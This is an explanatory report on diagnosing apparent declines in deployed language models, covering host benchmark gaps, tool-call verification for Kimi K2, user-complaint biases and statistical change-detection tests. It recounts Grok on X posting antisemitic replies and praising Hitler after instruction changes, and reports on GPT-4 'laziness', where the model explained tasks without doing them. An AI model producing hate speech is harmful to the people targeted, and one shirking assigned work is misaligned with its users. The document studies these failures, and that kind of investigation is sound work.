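OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Within days, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had tested it 32 times at each of several hosts on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores of 93.3% at six hosts, 83.3% at Amazon, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at a host called CompactifAI.

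The two lowest scores had different causes. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so its result is evidence about compression rather than serving. Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even though testers had asked for high. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to 93.3%, the same as the leaders.

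Nobody had explained Amazon's result by then. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Bedrock also trailed the best host by 6.3 points on a science test and 4.9% on an instruction-following test. But a different host came first on each test. The best of eleven scores is usually partly due to luck, so comparing every host with the winner exaggerates the gaps.

A fixed reference avoids this problem, and Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced one in August 2026. The firm runs the official weights on its own servers at the precision the developer recommends, and gives each host's accuracy as a percentage of that reference. The score averages three tests, which cover tool calls (the model's requests to run an outside program), hard science questions and recall from long documents. According to the firm's *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, testers use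 the same sampling settings everywhere but accept whatever maximum answer length each host allows, so the index measures what a customer gets from a host, including the effect of that limit.

The figures for November 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which covers 15 hosts. The table sets some of them beside the 2025 scores:

| Host | AIME, 15 August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy relative to reference, November 2026 |
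|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Nebius | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | Not tested | 83.3% | 78% |

Ten of the 15 hosts were between 97% and 104%. With so many comparisons, some of the small differences are probably noise.

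The last column can't show whether a host has improved or declined since 2025, because the tests are different. Together AI could have done as well on mathematics in 2026 as in 2025 and lost its points on tool calls, which AIME doesn't involve. In August 2026, some hosts scored 22% on the tool-calling test when the reference scored 37%. A host with only that weakness would score about 86% overall, so Together AI and Google Vertex probably had a larger gap on tool calls or a second problem.

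The lowest-scoring hosts for gpt-oss-120b and for another model, GLM-5.2, also produced only about half as many tokens per answer as the reference. A cap on output or a lower effort setting would shorten answers that much, but faulty arithmetic on a chip normally wouldn't. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest caps cut the model off while it was still reasoning, so they got half the reference's score or less on the science questions.

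Which host looks worst also depends on what counts as a failure. DeepInfra had an accuracy of 98%, but 31.6% of the requests testers sent there ended in an error, a rate-limit refusal, or a timeout.

#### Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, began testing other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 after noticing that they were inconsistent. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test replays a fixed set of conversations through a host and checks whether the model calls tools at the same points as it did on Moonshot's own API. Moonshot sells access to that API, so it gains when rivals look unreliable, but it has published the test and others can run it.

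vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's API made 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests, while the same model on vLLM made 218. Someone who saw only those two numbers might have suspected damaged weights.

The engineer first wrote out the complete input by hand and sent it to the model through a more basic interface, skipping the step in which vLLM assembles the conversation. Most of the failures disappeared. The same weights on the same machine could call tools properly, so the fault had to lie in that step. There turned out to be three problems in the surrounding software:

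- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then simply continued the conversation as text instead of answering it. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only those options that a model's formatting code explicitly declares, and this option was undeclared.
- If an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the formatting code pasted the list's raw programming notation into the conversation.
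- Kimi K2 labels each tool call in a fixed style. If the conversation contained labels from another system, the model sometimes copied their style, and vLLM then discarded the whole call as unreadable.

The first two problems changed the text the model received, so a tester who sends identical requests to two hosts can't assume that both copies of the model get identical input. The only sure way to check is to compare the final input token sequences, which few hosts show to customers.

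After the repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can choose, and it corrects the labels of old tool calls before the model sees them. Moonshot's baseline therefore reflects both the model and these safeguards, so a host can fall short of it by doing something wrong or by lacking the safeguards.

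Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd scores users complained about came from wrong sampling settings. The company fixed those settings on its own API, but further tests of other hosts still found widespread differences. Its newer set of six checks tests different parts of the system. For example, a quick test of reading text in pictures covers image handling, while long mathematics problems reveal faults in memory and quantization that short questions miss. A host that fails just one check has a good idea where to look. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

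Moonshot now also lets hosts try a model before its release. Its later model Kimi K3 was much more consistent across hosts. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives 11 hosts between 95% and 101% of the reference. The early access may have helped, but hosts have also had another year to improve their software, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

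Even a careful comparison of hosts leaves some things uncontrolled. Braintrust (2026) compared Kimi K3 at Moonshot and at the hosting company Fireworks, using the same 20 design tasks, tools, temperature and scoring code. Caching and account limits still differed, because each host sets its own.

### Grok on X in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people who tag it on the social network X, and the company also offers its models through other products. On 8 July 2025 the bot on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which had added a set of outdated instructions to the bot's input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's statement. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

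xAI's engineers tested the instructions with parts removed and identified three lines as the main causes. One was an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another was to reflect the tone of the post the bot was answering, and a third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI says these lines led the bot to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

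According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, xAI said the faulty code was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI's statement, reposted on the web page *groks instructies*, adds that no other service based on a Grok model was affected. This is plausible because the instructions belonged to the bot on X, but xAI released no data to support it, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of the other services from those 16 hours.

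If it is true, the weights did not produce such posts under every configuration, though they may still have contributed to the failure. The three lines are fairly mild, and many models might have responded with nothing worse than rudeness. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thinks it likely that a badly worded prompt and new training data acted together, though he has no direct evidence about the data. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also concludes that training probably contributed. If the prompt and training did interact, xAI could be right that the new code triggered the failure, and its critics could also be right that another model would not have failed this way.

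The other services also received different requests. On X the bot read whole threads, some written by people trying to provoke it. A developer using the API to summarise invoices would have seen nothing wrong even with the same three lines in the prompt. A fair test would first send the threads from 8 July to the same model through the API, with and without the lines, which is presumably similar to what xAI did in its experiments. It would then send the threads with the lines to several other companies' models, to show how much depended on Grok's weights. Outsiders could still run this second part because xAI has published the lines.

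The timing also makes the cause harder to identify. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added a different instruction, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) treats that change as the background to the posts. The worst posts began after the Monday night change, which supports xAI's account. But xAI removed both instructions on Tuesday, the same day it disabled the bot, so the end of the posts doesn't help distinguish between the two. The company then launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, so comparing the bot before and after that week would not separate the effects of new weights from those of new instructions.

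Grok 4 soon produced a similar symptom for a different reason. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler", as xAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). An investigator who checked other Grok products a week later and found that name might have wrongly concluded that the original fault was in the model.

### What region can stand for

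A border doesn't change how a computer works. When failures follow region, the region is standing in for something else, and each possibility predicts a different pattern:

| Region may stand for | What an investigator should find |
|---|---|
| Data centre or chip | People elsewhere have the failure when their requests go to the same servers |
| Law | The difference starts or stops when a rule or court order takes effect |
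| Time zone | The difference disappears when everyone's failures are compared hour by hour on one clock |
| Language | The failure follows the language across borders |
| Rollout order | Other regions develop the failure as the change reaches them |

Regional and hardware patterns can overlap. Anthropic says its three families of chips help it serve users around the world, so the data centre that serves a region may also determine which chip is used. A user's location is a poor guide to the data centre or the chip if the company sends overflow traffic abroad.

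Laws can also cause regional differences in failure reports. Turkey banned Grok in July 2025 after the bot insulted the country's president, and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* describes this as the first such ban there. Any fall in complaints from Turkey after the ban would be weak evidence that xAI's repair had worked, because fewer people could use the bot. An investigator would need to know how many users in Turkey still had access.

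Time zones alone could have produced regional differences in the same incident. The faulty instructions were live from about 11 p.m. on Monday to 3 p.m. on Tuesday in California, which was 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. on Tuesday in London. If people in both places are awake from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., Londoners could have seen the fault for 16 hours and Californians for eight. With equally active users, London would have had twice as many bad replies per person, although the bot was the same everywhere. Dividing each region's failures by its number of requests during those 16 hours would remove the difference.

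The order of a rollout can cause differences between platforms as well as between regions. Anthropic finished correcting its routing error on its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September 2025 but did not finish on Bedrock until 18 September. Someone who compared the platforms on 17 September might have found a difference that disappeared the next day.

#### Separating region from language

Region and language are especially hard to tell apart because most people in a region write in the same language. Suppose that a chatbot fails on 3% of requests in German and 1% of requests in English, wherever they come from. If 90% of requests from Germany and 2% of those from the United States are in German, and the rest are in English, the overall failure rate is 2.8% in Germany and 1.04% in the United States, so Germany appears to have a regional fault.

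Crossing the two attributes distinguishes the explanations:

| | If language matters | If region matters | If only the combination matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, from Germany | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| English, from Germany | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| German, from the United States | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| English, from the United States | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first and last rows, which contain nearly all the traffic, are the same under every explanation, so only the two middle rows can show which one is right. The combination of region and language might matter if, for example, servers in Germany had an outdated filter that mishandled German text.

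The few people in those rows, such as translators or tourists, may also ask unusual questions. An engineer should therefore send the same questions, in good German and good English, to the servers in both regions.

The same approach works for hosts. Liang (2025) mentions in *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation* that, soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, someone on X tested it in several languages and found that it seemed to do worse on Groq than elsewhere. One person's informal test is weak evidence, but a host could have such a fault even if it matches its rivals on English questions. To find it, a tester would have to run every language at every host.

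## What user complaints can show about who was affected

A post about one bad answer, such as the gpt-oss-120b answer in several languages, may alert engineers to a failure before any test does. Complaints often mention the app, the country or the subscription plan, so an investigator can count them by cohort. These counts cover only the people who complained, who may differ from the people who had the failure. Snow avoided this problem in his London cholera study by counting deaths, which didn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain.

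If a cohort sends $N$ requests, a share $q$ of them fail, and users report a share $\rho$ of the failures, the company receives $Nq\rho$ complaints. Dividing by the number of requests removes $N$, but a comparison of two cohorts still mixes failure with reporting:

$$\frac{\text{complaints per request in cohort 1}}{\text{complaints per request in cohort 2}} = \frac{q_1}{q_2} \times \frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}$$

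If subscribers are three times as likely as free users to report a failure, they will appear to have three times the failure rate even when the product fails equally often for both.

### From requests to users

Heavy users also meet more failures. If each request fails independently with probability $p$, a user who sends $n$ requests avoids every failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

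$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Requests sent | Chance of at least one failure if 1% of requests fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 36 | 30% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A survey could correctly find that a fault in 1% of requests had affected 30% of users. In the formula, $n$ should be the number of requests each user sent, because using the average overestimates the share of users affected. If half of the users send 2 requests and half send 70, the average of 36 gives 30%, but only 26% of users see a failure.

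With sticky routing, a user's requests don't fail independently, so $n$ in the formula has to be the number of conversations. Someone who sends 36 requests in three conversations of 12 has a 3% chance of encountering the fault, compared with 30% if each request were routed independently. Anthropic reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, but nobody can convert that figure into a share of requests without knowing how often people used the tool and how sticky the routing was.

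Stickiness can increase complaints even as it reduces the number of people affected. Suppose that people complain only after three bad answers. About 0.6% of these users would get three or more if failures were independent, compared with 3% if conversations were sticky. The company would then receive about five times as many complaints, even though a tenth as many users were affected and the same share of requests failed.

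### Who complains, and when

A few people can supply much of the feedback. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, where people who like neither answer can vote that "both are bad". The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. Experienced voters were also harsher. In the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad".

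Cohorts can also have different ways to report problems. During its Codex investigation, OpenAI added an improved feedback command to version 0.50 of the client and encouraged people to use it. Tibo reports that the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. These reports were useful for finding faults, but a comparison by client version would probably have shown more reports from version 0.50, even if it worked better than earlier versions.

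Publicity can make complaints surge even when the failure rate is steady, because a popular post can prompt people to report a failure they had ignored for months. An investigator can partly correct for this by plotting when each failure occurred instead of when the user reported it. If the surge consists of old failures, publicity is the more likely explanation. People remember recent failures better, though, so dates from session logs are more reliable than dates from memory.

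Polls have a similar weakness. In an Android Authority poll in autumn 2026, more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said that Google's Gemini had got worse and nearly a fifth had noticed no decline, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* (2026) points out that these were readers who chose to vote. If people who had noticed a decline were six times as likely to vote as those who hadn't, the true ratio would be 1 to 2.

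### Harsher judgments of unchanged models

People may also complain more because their standards have risen. To test this, Chen and colleagues used about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

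Voters rejected both answers more often over time. They did not know which models they were judging, so a model's reputation can't explain the trend. A change in who voted can't fully explain it either, because the rise also appeared when the researchers compared each voter's own votes over time. They identified voters by network address, though, so one "voter" may sometimes be an office or a household. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start, so people could still tell better answers from worse ones.

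The main rival explanation for the rise is that users asked harder questions. After the researchers accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts and the length of the conversation, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. For easy English prompts, it was 1.30 points a month. But the public data contain no prompt text, so the researchers had to rely on labels, which could miss some of the change in the questions.

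The drift was similar across models, so analysts can subtract it, as they do in difference-in-differences with a change that affects everyone. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes measured on other models' pairs, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. A company could do the same by keeping an old model in its blind ratings as a reference.

Rising standards may still create differences between cohorts. In the seven most common languages on Chatbot Arena, standards rose by 1.5 to 3.75 points a month. Dissatisfaction could therefore grow twice as fast in one language because its speakers' standards rose faster, and an investigator might mistakenly blame the model's training in that language.

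#### What people have been told about a model

Users' expectations can also come from how a model is described to them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models to use in three tasks. Participants first read a page that described their model accurately, as a better one, or as a worse one. Before using the model, those who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the description.

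People who had been promised too much still rated the model higher afterwards than other participants did, but lower than they had before. A complaint that a product has got worse may therefore come from someone who still thinks better of it than a satisfied user does. The experiment didn't test the effect of reading that a familiar product has declined, which is the usual situation after a viral complaint.

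Bad publicity may also have less effect than expected. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) describes an experiment with a sham AI system that did nothing. Participants still believed in its benefits after using it, even when the researchers had described it negatively.

### The lazy winter of 2023

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving shorter answers or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suspected that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down in December, and that the date in its system prompt led it to do the same.

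Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested this through the API by collecting 477 answers to a coding task with a May date and 477 to the same task with a December date. In his results, which Willison reprints, the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test gave a probability of less than one in four million for a difference this large by chance.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the answer lengths did not follow the bell curve that Lynch's t-test assumes. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. A t-test on samples as large as Lynch's usually tolerates some departure from a bell curve, so the objection alone doesn't refute Lynch's result. The trouble other people had reproducing it matters more. Even if the effect was real, answers 5%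 shorter would hardly explain why users thought the model was refusing to work.

Later research supports part of the idea. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date of 2024 in the system prompt and changed nothing else. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied by up to 6 percentage points between the best and worst dates but showed no consistent trend over the year, and the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. The study tested other models, and accuracy isn't the same as effort, but the results make a general winter slump unlikely.

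A change of date can also lead to honest complaints without any decline. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of test questions between right and wrong, in six models set to avoid random sampling. Overall scores changed much less because most of the switches cancelled out. If half went each way, the models would have answered about 2% of the questions correctly one day and incorrectly the next. People whose prompts stopped working have a reason to complain, while those whose prompts started working may not notice.

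None of this proves that GPT-4 was unchanged for its users. The update of 11 November could itself have caused the problem, and OpenAI said that a change might degrade only some prompts. In February 2024, Altman said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, 2024), which suggests OpenAI had found something to improve.

A company's denial might not cover everything that could have changed. When people complained about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic said it had changed neither the model nor the inference pipeline, the software that runs the model. But the complaint quoted in The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* was about the web interface, which has its own system prompt. Anthropic did not mention that prompt in its statement, although it began publishing its system prompts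 to be more transparent.

### Case definitions and control groups

Epidemiologists often have to investigate an outbreak from the patients who happened to see a doctor. They begin with a case definition, a rule for who counts as a case. For a coding tool, a case might be any user whose session log confirms that, between 1 and 14 June, the tool deleted a file without being asked to. A complaint that the tool "got worse" would be too vague to count.

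The investigator should define a case before comparing cohorts, and leave the suspected cause out of the definition. If only people with the new client can be cases, the new client will appear to have caused every case.

The next step is a case-control comparison, which starts with people who had the failure and people who did not, and asks how many in each group were exposed to the suspected cause. Suppose that 50 reports of deleted files meet the definition. The investigator checks which client those users had, and does the same for 200 randomly chosen users without the failure:

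| | New client | Old client | Odds of having the new client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted file (cases) | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Random users without the failure | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |
| Reported outdated advice about a software library | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of exposure among the cases by the odds among the controls:

$$\frac{30/20}{60/140} = 3.5$$

The 200 controls take the place of a denominator because they show how common the new client is. When a failure is rare, the odds ratio is close to the rate ratio, so the new client appears to make deletions about 3.5 times as common (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6).

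But all 50 cases come from people who complained, and the new client may have a more prominent feedback button. The third row helps to check this. Outdated advice about a library comes from the weights, so the client should have no effect on how often it happens. The people who reported it nevertheless had the new client much more often than random users did. Using them as the controls gives

$$\frac{30/20}{50/50} = 1.5$$

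with an interval from 0.75 to 3.0. Most of the apparent effect was a difference in reporting, and chance could explain the rest. Epidemiologists use a similar design to study flu vaccines. They compare patients who test positive for flu with patients who had similar symptoms but tested negative, because both groups were willing to see a doctor.

The second comparison works only if the new client affects reporting of both failures equally and doesn't cause the second failure. If it also caused outdated advice, perhaps by turning off web search, the odds ratio would be too low. Publicity can make the reporting unequal. After a popular post blames the new client for deleting files, that client's users may become more likely to report deletions but not outdated advice. The investigator could then use only reports from before the post, if there are enough.

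### Faults that complaints exposed

Despite these biases, users have found faults that companies' own tests missed. After its problems in 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not captured the decline users were describing, and said that users' examples and the patterns across different uses had helped it isolate the bugs. In 2026, its staff use and evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. Anthropic said that people who sent feedback from Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the faults.

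Those complaints had looked much like the unconfirmed ones of 2024. When Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) appeared on 16 April, Anthropic had acknowledged the lower default effort but not the caching bug, which it had fixed six days earlier. Some users suspected that the company was saving computing power for other models, but Anthropic denied this. The users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but Anthropic's later account of the three changes doesn't support their explanation.

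Heavy users are unrepresentative, but they can be especially helpful because they can gather evidence that an occasional user could not. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analysed thousands of Claude Code sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Her dates only partly fit Anthropic's account, since the first of the three changes came in March.

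Companies tend to publish detailed accounts when complaints lead them to a fault, so these cases probably overstate how often complainants are right. OpenAI's report on Codex is a partial exception, because it describes a long search that found no single large problem. Still, reports of answers that switched languages were traced to the rare constrained-sampling bug, and the improved feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that ran it. A bug that rare would barely change an average, but engineers can confirm that it exists by reproducing one reported example, even if the person who reported it is an unusual user.

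## What outsiders can infer from a partial rollout

An engineer at OpenAI can trace a reported Codex conversation to the machine that ran it, but the user who reported it has only the conversation. People outside a company usually don't know how it chose who would get a change, so they can't tell whether it ran a random test or released the change to subscribers first. They also lack the total numbers of users or conversations needed to calculate failure rates. They rarely know what else the company was changing at the time, so they may blame the one change they can see.

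Outsiders can send the same prompts from many accounts, keep dated logs of the answers, and pool their results. They can also change the settings on their own computers, which sometimes lets them run a small randomised experiment without the company's help.

### Sampling across accounts

If a change has reached a share $s$ of users, the chance that $n$ independent accounts include at least one exposed account is $1-(1-s)^n$, the same formula as for a user's chance of meeting at least one failure:

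| Share of users exposed | Accounts for a 90% chance | Accounts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 |

The accounts must be independent under the company's method of assigning the change. If it assigns whole organisations, 45 accounts at one firm count as one draw. If it starts with paying customers in the United States, none of 45 free accounts in France will be exposed at that stage. Volunteers with different plans, countries and devices are therefore better than one person who opens 45 accounts.

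Including an exposed account helps only if the testers can recognise it. Suppose a change cuts the average answer to some prompt from 400 words to 250, and individual answers typically vary by 80 words. A single answer of 320 words could come from either version. If each account sends the prompt 20 times, its average typically varies by only about 18 words, so the two or three exposed accounts will stand out from the rest.

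Outsiders need many more requests when failures are rare. Suppose the change raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 2%, and each of the 45 accounts sends 150 requests. The exposed accounts would have about seven failures between them and the others about six, so outsiders could learn little from the total. But the exposed accounts would average three failures each, and an unexposed account would have three or more only about once in 2,000 times.

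The number of test accounts that show the change gives a rough estimate of the share of all accounts that have it. If 3 of 45 test accounts show the change, the best estimate is 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 18%. If none do, the share is probably below 6.4%, provided the test could detect the change. Repeating the test daily can distinguish a staged rollout from an A/B test. In a staged rollout, more accounts should switch to the new version as the days pass, whereas in an A/B test the same few accounts should keep it for weeks.

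Volunteers should agree on the prompts and the number of repetitions before they start, and publish every result. Otherwise, people who get strange answers will be more likely to report them, and the sample will have the same bias as complaints.

### Testing whether two sources give the same answers

Comparing the average length of answers will miss a change that doesn't affect length. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a more general test of whether two sources produce the same distribution of answers. The sources could be an API this month and the same API last month or, for an open-weight model, a hosting company's API and the published weights run on the tester's own computer.

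The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the sources are identical, an answer from one should match an answer from the other about as well as two answers from a single source match each other. Let $k_{PP}$ and $k_{QQ}$ be the average number of matches within each source and $k_{PQ}$ the average between them. The distance between the sources is

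$$k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}$$

Suppose two answers from the old version match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the new version also match at 12, and one from each match at 9. The distance is $12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$. To check whether chance could produce this distance, a tester can randomly divide all the answers into two groups many times and calculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of these divisions give a distance at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the versions differ.

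In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia, and took an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as a model's), so it would miss such a change about a quarter of the time. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

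The researchers then tested nine companies that hosted four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 of 31 endpoints (a model at a particular host) produced a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag one or two of 31 endpoints by chance even if all of them matched Meta's weights, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Quantization, altered settings or faulty software could have caused them, and the answers weren't necessarily worse.

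#### How a partial rollout weakens the test

Pooling answers from exposed and unexposed users makes a change much harder to detect. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the old version, $R$ the distribution from the new version, and $s$ the new version's share of the pooled answers. The pool has the distribution

$$Q = (1-s)P + sR$$

The difference between $Q$ and $P$ is $s(R-P)$, where $s$ is the share of answers that come from the new version. The test squares this difference, so the distance shrinks by a factor of $s^2$. It falls from 6 to 1.5 when half of the answers come from the new version, and to 0.015 when 5% do. A test with 250 answers has almost no chance of detecting a distance of 0.015.

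If the company assigns versions by account, testers can avoid this dilution by testing each account separately against answers saved before the rollout. But testing many accounts makes false alarms more likely. If 5% of 45 accounts are exposed, a test with the error rates above would produce, on average, about two false alarms and fewer than two real detections. Retesting the flagged accounts with fresh prompts would reduce those averages to 0.1 false alarms and 1.3 real detections.

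Separate accounts don't help if the company assigns each request at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) studies a similar case, in which a host sends only some requests to a cheaper, quantized version of Google's Gemma model. It measures how the power of several tests changes as that share grows. The paper's own method, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a copy of the model that the tester runs. The tester ranks the API's answer among the copy's answers, using a score based on the copy's probabilities. If both sources are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks across many prompts is evidence of a difference.

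This method requires the original weights, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude. It was designed partly to stop hosts from cheating. A dishonest host that recognised a tester's unusual prompts could send those to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

#### Watching an API over time

Testing an API every hour would reveal when it changed, but it gets expensive. One project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method for APIs that report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of those probabilities. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests because of the other requests in the batch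 and the chips that process them, so the researchers compare averages over many requests.

To measure how well this works, they made 290 altered versions of five small models, some of which had received only one extra step of training. They scored each method by how well it separated changed models from unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
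|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The low score for Model Equality Testing doesn't contradict its earlier power of 77.4%, since many of these changes were far smaller than quantization.

Hourly monitoring also makes false alarms a much bigger problem. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year for every endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints for more than four months, comparing each set of 24 hourly answers with the next. They flagged a difference only if it was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. They asked four companies about earlier ones, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.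 Nobody therefore knows how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many real changes the method missed.

Monitoring that compares each day with the one before could miss a staged rollout. If a company extends a change to another 10% of requests each day for ten days, consecutive days differ by only a tenth of the full effect. Comparing each day with a fixed week from before the rollout would eventually show the full effect.

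The method has other limits. When the researchers surveyed OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many model providers, only 23% of working endpoints reported the probabilities. The method can also miss a change that affects only later tokens. Most importantly, outsiders can't tell from the probabilities whether a change came from new weights or from new software or chips. In one case, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

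*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to reduce the cost of monitoring. It lists system prompt changes, quantization and further training among the possible changes to a deployed model. A user who detects a difference can't tell from that alone which of these changes took place.

### Hidden reasoning and worse results in Claude Code

Stella Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code drew on an unusually large set of logs. The developer benvanik (2026) published the full analysis, which Claude produced from his records, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis covers 6,852 sessions from 30 January to 1 April 2026, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls.

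In early March, the text of the model's reasoning began to disappear from the logs:

| Date | Share of reasoning blocks with hidden text |
|---|---|
| Until 4 March | 0% |
| 5 March | 1.5% |
| 7 March | 24.7% |
| 8 March | 58.4% |
| 10–11 March | Over 99% |
| From 12 March | 100% |

The analysis treats this as a staged deployment that "correlates precisely" with a fall in quality independently reported on 8 March. But the percentages are shares of reasoning blocks in these logs, not of Claude Code users. If Anthropic had switched each user over once, one person's sessions should have changed together. The gradual rise could mean that Anthropic assigned the change by session, or that old sessions stayed open on an earlier version of the program while new ones started with the change.

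#### What the logs established

The logs are good evidence that the reasoning text disappeared within about a week, and that Claude worked differently in these sessions in March than in early February. For example, it read fewer files per edit. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% in the period the analysis calls good to 33.7% between 8 and 23 March.

They are much weaker evidence about the cause. The table compares the number of files read per edit with changes that Anthropic has acknowledged:

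| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking became the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort fell, hiding began |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Hiding reached 100% |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |

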